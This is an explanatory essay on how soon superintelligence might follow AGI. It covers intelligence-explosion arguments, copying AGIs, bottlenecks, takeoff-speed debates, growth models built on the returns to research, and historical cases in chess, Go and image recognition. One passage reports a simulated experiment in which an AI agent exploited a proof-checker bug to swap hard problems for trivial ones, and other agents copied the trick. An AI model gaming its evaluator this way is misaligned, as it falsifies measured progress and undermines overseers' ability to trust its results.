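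That finding is also less clear because it depends on the scale. A lead of 400 points in chess ratings means odds of about ten to one, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Chalmers concedes that his own argument has the same problem, because if it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. For an explosion, the relevant measure is how much more AI research a better system can do, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings show.

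Thorstad's argument is stronger on how much growth an intelligence explosion would require. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it would take twenty. Fast growth also tends to level off. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. By 2019 the United Nations was projecting that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. An advocate of an explosion therefore has to show that AI is improving quickly today and also explain why that pace would last through many doublings of intelligence.

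How much Thorstad's argument matters for the gap between AGI and superintelligence depends on where superintelligence begins. He is writing about machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The AI Futures Project sets a much lower threshold, an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. Someone who uses that threshold can agree with most of Thorstad's paper and still expect a gap of a year or two. The abstract of a talk at the AI & Humanity Lab, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities enough to affect safety.

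### Many copies of one system

Superintelligence could also follow AGI without any machine that is cleverer than a good human expert. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop this argument, which rests on copying:

1. An AGI is software, so its owner can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned.
2. With more computing power, the owner can run more copies or run them faster.
3. The copies can divide up a problem and share what they find out.
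4. Large, well-organised groups of people can do things that no individual can.
5. So a large enough group of AGIs could outperform any human organisation, and would then count as a superintelligence.

A company could train one AGI in tax law, copy it, and have a thousand tax lawyers the same afternoon, whereas a new human expert takes more than twenty years to grow up and study. Genewein and colleagues list other advantages that grow with computing power. Digital minds can take in several books in seconds, keep far more in working memory, move to better hardware, and stop and restart without loss. Identical copies can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their internal settings.

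The number of AGI copies could grow very fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) rises about tenfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3, which multiply to 11.25. If these trends continue, a company that can run 1,000 copies of its first AGI could run 10,000 a year later and a million after three years. They also cite an estimate that AI populations would grow 25-fold a year, which would give more than 15 million copies after three years.

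The weakest part of the argument is the inference from large groups of people to large groups of AI copies. Human organisations benefit from having members who know different things and make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all overlook the same flaw. Genewein and colleagues say nobody yet knows how much more intelligent such a uniform group can become than its members. Today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel and specialise little. Some work can't be divided at all because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

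This argument also depends on the definition of AGI. Genewein and colleagues' AGI only has to match the median human, and a million people of median ability could not do the work of a physics laboratory, though superhuman skills in some fields would help. The argument is much more convincing if AGI has to match top experts. Copying it would then produce the equivalent of a very large group of experts, which is the benchmark in their definition of superintelligence, and the copies would be faster and better coordinated than the human group.

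The argument from copying requires fewer assumptions about future research than any other argument for a short gap. It would hold even if nobody improved the first AGI's abilities, as long as companies could supply enough chips and electricity to run the copies.

### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Groups of AGIs are one of four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. Developers could also keep scaling up models, data and computing power, or discover a new kind of AI, perhaps one that learns from far less data. The fourth route is for AI systems to improve AI systems (recursive self-improvement). The routes don't exclude one another, and progress on one may help the others.

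Recursive self-improvement can take several forms. The most familiar is AI that writes better code or designs better chips for its successors. An AI can also improve by learning from data it produces. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by learning from games against itself, while its design stayed the same. A group of AIs can improve by dividing its work more efficiently and using the computing power it saves to add members, which allows further specialisation.

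Only scaling has a long enough history for forecasters to fit a model to it. Recursive self-improvement has no precedent, and Genewein and colleagues say that it could explode, fizzle out fairly quickly or do anything in between. Superintelligence could also follow AGI quickly without an explosion. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, steady scaling or a growing population of AGI copies might be enough, so refuting the intelligence explosion would remove only one reason to expect superintelligence soon after AGI.

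### What could slow progress down

Genewein and colleagues also list seven possible bottlenecks, and pair each one with something that might overcome it.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | High-quality human text may run out this decade | Simulations, practice with automatic feedback, and data that models generate themselves |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Revenue from AI, and more efficient hardware and algorithms |
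| Limits of neural networks | Today's methods may be unable to produce AGI or anything beyond it | New methods, which AI weaker than AGI could help to find |
| Harder research | Researchers make the easy discoveries first | Large numbers of AI researchers that choose better experiments |
| New concepts | Models trained on human ideas may be unable to form new ones | Groups of AIs, or systems that learn directly from the physical world |
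| Evaluation | Nobody has a fast, reliable way to score general ability above human level | AI that helps to write tests and check answers |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or a public backlash may lead governments to restrict AI | Economic and military competition |

They answer the objection that research is getting harder with a calculation. Sustaining Moore's law came to require 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company can run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about fifteen months. They concede that this growth rate includes extra spending on hardware, so reaching that number at the same cost would take somewhat longer. On this view, AI could stay ahead of the growing difficulty of research for quite some time.

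The reply covers only the thinking, though, and researchers also have to run experiments and wait for results. Thorstad calculates that if nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. A bottleneck like that would rule out a takeoff of hours or days. But AI research at ten times the usual speed would still do a decade's work in a year, so the gap between AGI and superintelligence could still be quite short.

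The difficulty of forming new concepts, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, would affect superintelligence more than AGI. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with text that contains only the science known before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. Existing models inherited these concepts from people, who took centuries to develop and test them. If superintelligence has to make such discoveries itself, it will need to check them against the physical world, and progress may slow to the pace of experiments. AI has since helped to prove famous conjectures, but Genewein and colleagues classify theorem-proving as mostly exploration within concepts that people supplied.

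This objection is serious if the system has to surpass people in every science. It applies less to AI research, where most experiments run on computers.

Evaluation is a more immediate problem for recursive self-improvement, because a system that improves itself needs some way to measure improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to other agents. Some agents objected, tried to alert the conference's organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. If a self-improving system had a similar flaw in its scoring, its scores could rise rapidly while its real abilities did not improve. Human checking would reduce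 that risk but slow the process down.

People might also stop on purpose. Chalmers thought the most likely reason for an intelligence explosion not to happen was that people would lack the motivation to build more intelligent machines or would actively prevent it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government probably wouldn't prevent it, for fear that another country would get there first.

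### Slow effects and fast laboratories

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone. Their AI Snake Oil essay contrasts it with the atomic bomb, which everyone could see had worked and which changed world politics almost at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because no level of ability has special significance and businesses will need decades to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise around the technology.

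This is a strong argument about the economy, but it has little bearing on how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI. A company could go from AGI to superintelligence inside its own data centres while most hospitals were still deciding whether to buy the AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. Under this distinction, an AI's capability could increase quickly even if its power grew slowly.

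Narayanan and Kapoor also have an objection about capability. They say AI already automates a significant part of AI research without having removed the other obstacles. Some abilities may require data from real social interaction, computing costs money, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglect those that would lead to breakthroughs. Millions of automated researchers trained in the same way might do this even more. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and they want early warning systems for it.

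*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025), written jointly by people who expect a fast takeoff and people who don't, shows that their disagreement is narrower than it appears. Both sides expect AI to behave mostly like an ordinary technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AGI on a demanding definition. They also expect AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, even as it reaches the top of existing benchmarks. They still disagree about whether strong AGI will come soon and what would happen after it.

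### AI that is almost AGI

All of this treats AGI as the moment when AI begins to speed up its own development. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, challenged that picture in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI will already be very useful, and people will use it.
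3. So progress will speed up before the better AI arrives, and the better AI will make less of a difference than it would have made on its own.

Christiano proposed a test based on world output, without reference to AGI. He expected output to double over some four-year period, or about 19% growth a year, before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with a sudden jump. At present growth rates, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double.

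A common argument for a rapid step appeals to evolution. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains and are only about three times as large, but humans have science and cities and chimpanzees don't. Perhaps AI will cross a similar threshold. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so they were much worse at it than their brains would have allowed. AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can, which leaves less room for a sudden leap.

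Technologies sometimes improve in sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals, and finds that a 2007 jump in computer chess equaled slightly more than five years. A jump of that size in AI's research ability could let developers skip several of Christiano's "slightly worse" systems. So his argument makes a smooth approach more likely but not certain.

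Recent experience mostly supports him. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress, even though current systems don't meet many definitions of AGI. Chalmers noted in 2010 that systems below human level could in principle begin recursive improvement, but he thought it was not obvious that such systems would exist.

If weaker AI speeds up research before AGI arrives, AGI comes sooner, but the gap between AGI and superintelligence can stay the same. In an invented example, research without help from AI would take ten years to reach AGI and fourteen to reach superintelligence. In a sudden scenario, AI contributes nothing to research until AGI arrives and then makes it eight times as fast, so AGI comes after ten years and superintelligence six months later. In a gradual scenario, weaker AI doubles the pace of research after four years' worth of progress and doubles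 it again after eight years' worth, so AGI comes after six and a half years. AGI then raises the pace to eight times the original, and superintelligence again follows six months later.

The gap between AGI and superintelligence is the same in both cases, but in the gradual one, progress visibly accelerates for two and a half years before AGI arrives, and superintelligence comes three and a half years sooner. A short gap therefore doesn't imply a sudden jump, and a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can reach superintelligence earlier than a fast one.

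If he is right, the gap depends even more on which system people call AGI. In the same gradual scenario, someone who applied the term to the AI available after four years would measure a gap of three years, while someone who waited for the system available after six and a half years would measure six months.

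## Growth models of automated AI research

Once AI systems do AI research, better software lets a company run more of them on the same chips, but each further improvement takes more work to find. Several economists and forecasters have modeled these two effects. Which one dominates in their models depends largely on one number, the returns to research (r).

### When progress speeds up

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how many copies of an AI a company can run on a fixed set of chips. Let C be all the research anyone has ever done to improve it. Suppose that

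$$S = C^{r}$$

If r is 2, doubling C makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much research to double S. The rest needs only school algebra:

1. To double S, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling multiplies C by the same factor again, from a higher starting point, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. Once AI does the research, doubling S also doubles the number of researchers, so the work gets done twice as fast.
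4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the previous one.

When r is above 1, this factor is below 1, so progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress slows, and when r is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. The table shows ten doublings, which make the software 1,024 times as efficient, assuming the first takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten |
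|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 15 days | 14 months |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 3.6 years | 13 years |

The model treats a better AI only as more copies of the old one. It leaves out the chips that experiments need, the months spent training each new model, and the difficulty of coordinating a workforce that keeps doubling. It also sets no upper limit on efficiency, so at r = 1.4 the software would go through infinitely many doublings in under 17 months, which can't happen. The model starts on the day AI takes over all the research and ignores whatever partly automated research achieved before then.

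The equation comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. In 2023 Tom Davidson built a "compute-centric" model of AI takeoff that also included spending on chips, research on hardware and partial automation. In later work at Forethought, a research organisation, Davidson mostly holds the number of chips fixed and asks whether software alone could sustain an explosion, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. It could be especially fast because it would not require building new factories.

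### Estimating r

If research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, r is the time effort takes to double divided by the time efficiency takes to double. For example, if effort doubles every twelve months and efficiency doubles every six, r is 2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects estimates of how fast algorithms have improved in several fields. The computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. It halved every four to six months for translation and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though these rates were measured over much shorter periods. Outside AI, nearly half of the algorithm families in one study had hardly improved in decades.

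The training efficiency of language models is estimated to double about every eight months, with a range of five to 14. The cost of running them has halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of six months for both training and running efficiency. This equals a fourfold gain a year, within the three- to sixfold range that Genewein and colleagues give for training efficiency. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their estimate of r as 1 to 4.

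An explosion is compatible with ideas getting harder to find, although people often raise this difficulty as an objection. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, documented the trend and found that sustaining Moore's law came to require 18 times as many researchers. In the model above, a fixed human workforce takes longer over each doubling than the last, whatever r is (1.64 times as long at r = 1.4). An explosion depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to make up for this.

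Moore's law had an r of about 5, meaning that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, but this didn't cause an explosion because transistors didn't do the research. Most fields have less favourable returns to research than AI software, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) suspect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that AI software will come to resemble them. They account for this in one of five adjustments to an estimate of r from computer vision.

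| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training, for instance by fine-tuning | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer look for methods that work only on bigger hardware | 1.7 |
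| Returns will have worsened by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large corrections in opposite directions happen to cancel. For the multiplier in the second row, small machine learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 2. With 1.7 the final r would be about 1.0, which is the threshold, and with 2.5 it would be about 1.5. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which puts the chance that progress accelerates at roughly 60%.

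Other estimates are no more certain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measure research effort by counting published papers, but they note that this misses ideas borrowed from elsewhere, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. Counting university research effort as well might raise r, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research. An earlier estimate by Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess. The table gives the figures as Tadepalli collects them, and the ranges are not all of the same statistical kind.

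| Estimate | Main evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of AI | None given | 1–4 |

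Most of the central figures are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below it. In the simple model, ten doublings would take nine months at one end of Tadepalli's range and almost 900 years at the other.

### How much progress in a year?

Davidson and Houlden forecast how far progress would go, not just whether it would accelerate. They start with AI that can do all the work of an AI company's researchers. They imagine that it replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which provides 900 times as much labour.

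Having 30 times as many researchers who each think 30 times as fast would speed up software progress by much less than 900 times, because experiments still take chips and people or AIs who work at the same time often duplicate one another. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, the faster thinking speeds up progress about 5.5 times and the extra researchers multiply that by only 2.8, for a total of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers imply figures from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

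They also change the rule for how long each doubling takes:

$$\text{next doubling time} = \text{last doubling time} \times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

The parameter p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour suddenly doubles. The simple model has p = 1. Davidson and Houlden's median is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 23%. If r stays the same, a lower p brings every case closer to steady growth, because extra researchers speed up progress less and a shortage of them slows it less. With p = 0.3, the ten doublings would take 23 months at r = 1.4 and just under four years at r = 0.7. The time would rise from nine months to 18 months at one end of Tadepalli's range and fall from 900 years to ten years at the other.

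Finally, they limit how efficient software can become, and in the model r falls steadily as software nears that limit. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, and they assume that training the first AI able to take over the research would need 10^28. AI would therefore have to become ten thousand times as efficient to learn as efficiently as a person. They guess that much more improvement is possible beyond that, since people live too briefly to absorb much data and spend little of their time on focused study. Overall, they allow for software becoming between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient, and call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

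Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times with different values. The second column gives how often the model produced the stated amount of progress, measured at the recent pace of progress from chips and software combined. The last column gives the odds if software kept its initial speed-up, with no feedback.

| Progress | Odds in the model | Odds with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth within a year | 57% | 60% |
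| 10 years' worth within a year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years' worth within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years' worth within four months | 12% | 0% |

The odds without feedback follow from the range for the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent progress, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software research to run at six times its recent pace. The initial speed-up has a 60% chance of being at least that large. Over a full year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out, so the headline forecast depends mostly on the initial speed-up. The value of r matters mainly for short, extreme bursts of progress.

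The results hardly change if each new generation of AI has to be trained from scratch, or if AI gradually speeds up research beforehand. Davidson and Houlden still describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a million times as many researchers and no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments. Or they might design such good small experiments that they needed far fewer chips. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research chips K and labour L in a standard formula:

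$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

F is the effective amount of research and γ is the weight on chips. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows what happens if labour grows a millionfold, chips stay the same and the two have equal weight.

| σ | Growth in effective research | What an explosion requires |
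|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times | Ideas that get easier to find over time |
| 1 | 1,000 times | r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1 |
| 2 | About 250,000 times | r must exceed 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually caps research, however many AIs are doing it. An intelligence explosion could then happen only if ideas became easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If they did, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

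To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computing and employees from 2014 to 2024. If companies buy many more chips per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages, chips and employees are good substitutes. Their first estimate was 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with 2.58% more computing per employee. If that estimate is right, a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

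The second estimate measures computing input by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Computing became cheaper, but the best models grew so much that each such experiment became more expensive. This estimate put σ at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments, so an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would fail.

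The data are too limited to show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could badly distort the second estimate.

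Ho and Whitfill consider the middle case, σ = 1. They estimate that companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing, which leaves labour with a weight of one third, so every estimate of r must be divided by three. This lowers their central figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and their other central estimates are also below 1.

Davidson and Houlden had reduced r by only a quarter for this reason, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the best models, and that researchers have been making progress even though the number of these experiments a company can run hasn't grown much. If they had divided r by three instead, their later adjustments would have brought it down to about 0.5, so this disagreement determines whether the model predicts an explosion.

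Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of old data will add little, so they propose experiments. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would show how far small experiments can replace large ones.

### Work that AI can't yet do, and work that can't be split up

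Tadepalli questions the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Under the usual equations, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

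An explosion happens only if AI both needs less computing per task and takes on new tasks. The work left to humans limits progress if AI needs less computing but can't take on new tasks. If AI takes on new tasks without needing less computing for each, the company has to divide the same computing among more tasks. So there are two versions of r, one for each condition, and the lower one determines whether an explosion happens.

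To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. Each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still did half of all research, one doubling would leave them with 20% and the next with 8%. The resulting estimate is 3.45, well above the threshold, while efficiency returns are only 1.07.

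When Tadepalli varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of cases.

Estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. One, based on the prices of running open models, is that software becomes 3.2 times as efficient each year. For another, researchers retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on using more computing power, and that the rest amounted to about 9% a year. If efficiency on a fixed set of chips grew only at that 9% rate, r would be around 0.1, and there would be no software explosion. Tadepalli gives this low figure some weight but relies more on the others.

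The model leaves out the chips used in experiments, so it doesn't address Whitfill and Wu's objection. Its bottleneck is human work, which AI can gradually take over. Automation is also never complete in the model, and AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a limit on how much research can usefully be done at once. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and build on the results, but the usual models imply that enough researchers could. Trammell's limit rises as people or AIs invent better ways to divide up research and combine the results.

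If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. In this model, an r above 1 would no longer guarantee a software explosion, though an r below 1 would still rule one out. Hardly anyone has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests doing so by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

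### Adding chips and money

In reality, companies would keep buying chips, and AI could help to design and make them. Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress can accelerate it together. As an invented example, suppose that the same automated research improves software in proportion to C^0.7 and chips in proportion to C^0.5. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on software multiplied by chips, so it grows in proportion to C^1.2, and progress accelerates because the combined exponent is above 1.

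*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of industries in which discoveries in one industry make research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite output in the equations, within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The simulation is described as simple in the abstract, and the six-year result is better treated as evidence that small amounts of automation can add up than as a forecast of a date.

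Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration without the others: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two more likely loops are also slower, because they involve factories and equipment. Someone who doubts that software alone can sustain acceleration may therefore still expect progress to accelerate, but over years instead of months.

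### From more efficient software to superintelligence

None of these equations has a variable for superintelligence. To turn doublings into a date for superintelligence, a forecaster has to say how much better the software must become and how that improvement would change an AI's abilities.

Forecasters usually relate growth models to AI capabilities through effective compute, which has grown about tenfold a year. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a millionfold increase, or six years of growth at that pace, would bring. A company that began with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. Each AI's lead over the best human researchers would be nearly three times those researchers' lead over the median researcher at a leading AI company. This exceeds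 the AI Futures Project's threshold of twice that lead, but only for AI research.

Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, the 30,000 AIs at the start might already be superintelligent at AI research if they worked together as well as people do. They could do 900,000 person-years of work in a year, several times the 200,000 in the definition's test. To count as superintelligent overall, they would still have to pass that test on virtually all other tasks.

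The relationship between effective compute and ability is also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes. If effective compute grows exponentially, abilities might grow in proportion to it, and so also exponentially. Or each equal step in ability might take ten times as much compute as the last, so the same growth in compute would bring only steady progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that the recent relationship continues. To give a sense of scale, they note that going from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT took three years, and reaching OpenAI's o3 took another three.

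In a rough comparison with *AI 2027*, Davidson and Houlden suppose that going from automated AI research to superintelligence at AI research would take about six years' worth of progress, and that reaching superintelligence in every field would take another four. Their model gives about an 18% chance of ten years' worth of progress in one year. On those assumptions, that is the chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of fully automated AI research, without any new chips. The gap between AGI and superintelligence could be longer if AGI comes before AI can take over the research, or shorter if it comes after.

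The value of r also determines how much the forecast date depends on the definition of superintelligence. A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings. In the simple model, with a first doubling of three months, these take 16 months at r = 1.4, only two months longer than the first ten. At r = 1 they take five years, twice as long as the first ten, and at r = 0.7 they take 274 years instead of 13. The contrast is smaller with Davidson and Houlden's allowance for duplicated work, under which 20 doublings take three years at r = 1.4 and 13 years at r = 0.7. Forecasters who expect a strong feedback loop can therefore give similar dates even when they disagree about where superintelligence begins, but a higher threshold can add many years to the forecasts of those who expect a weak one.

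## How long machines took to pass the human range in single fields

Growth models don't specify how much an AI must improve to go from matching an ordinary person to surpassing the best one. If the range of human ability is narrow compared with the pace of machine progress, an AI that reaches the bottom of the range will soon pass the top. Computers have already crossed the human range in several individual fields, which gives forecasters some historical evidence.

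### Chess, Go, images and StarCraft

| Field | Beginner level | Top human level | Clear superiority | Beginner to top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1997 or 2006 | About 2014 | 40 or 49 years |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | October 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015, disputed | Not established | 3 years |
| StarCraft | About 1998 | About 2019 | Not established | About 21 years |

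The first complete chess program played at a rating of about 800, a beginner's level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), though the sources for that figure are poor. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902. Kasparov's was 2851 at the time. By 2020, the highest rating any human had reached was 2882, and the best program was rated 3558.

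Machines also took decades to pass the human range in Go, despite the game's reputation for having fallen suddenly. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs were already better than beginners by 1987. AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Five months later, DeepMind had a version that won 89 of 100 games against the one that had played Ke Jie. By the chess rating formula, that is a lead of about 363 points. Chess programs gained about 47 points a year after 2006, so they needed nearly eight years to improve by the same amount. The 2014 date in the table is based on this calculation.

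Image recognition has the shortest interval and the least certain dates. In the ImageNet test, a person or program sees a picture and has five guesses at its category. Five untrained people tested for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) had a median score of 81%. A program called AlexNet scored 84.7% in 2012, and another, ResNet, scored 95.5% in 2015. The top human score, 94.9%, comes from one person who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 images. With a sample of that size, ResNet's lead of 0.6 percentage points could easily be chance.

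Many human errors on ImageNet also involve fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* describes a later study that allowed several correct labels for each picture and separated living things from objects. The median person then scored 99% and the best model 95%. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that people still outperformed models in real-world applications, even though the models did well on standard datasets.

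Programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level at StarCraft, a computer game released in 1998, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). The starting date is hard to determine because the game's built-in opponent had access to information that human players don't have.

### Why the end came so quickly in Go

Chess programs improved largely by looking further ahead. Each extra move multiplies the number of possible positions by about 35, so every small gain required faster hardware or better ways to ignore bad moves, both of which came gradually. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of the program Stockfish and attributes 30–50% of about a decade's progress in computer chess to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

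In Go, each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the possible positions by about 250, and programmers couldn't write good rules for judging which player was ahead. Programs reached strong amateur level around 2011 but remained well below the best professionals. AlphaGo instead used neural networks that learned to judge positions. An expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016) called it the first clear hybrid of deep learning and algorithmic search. Part of the sudden improvement also came from DeepMind's much greater spending on hardware. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips in its October 2015 match, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

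AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, started with only the rules and random moves. By playing against itself on thousands of specialised chips, it reached superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi within 24 hours. Researchers had needed decades to find a method that good, but one training run then crossed the whole human range in a day. AlphaZero had no human games to imitate, so human skill did not limit what it could learn.

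An AI company's first AGI might be like AlphaZero partway through training, needing little more than additional computing power to become superintelligent. If each further advance needs a new idea, the decades of work on computer chess are a better guide to how long superintelligence would take.

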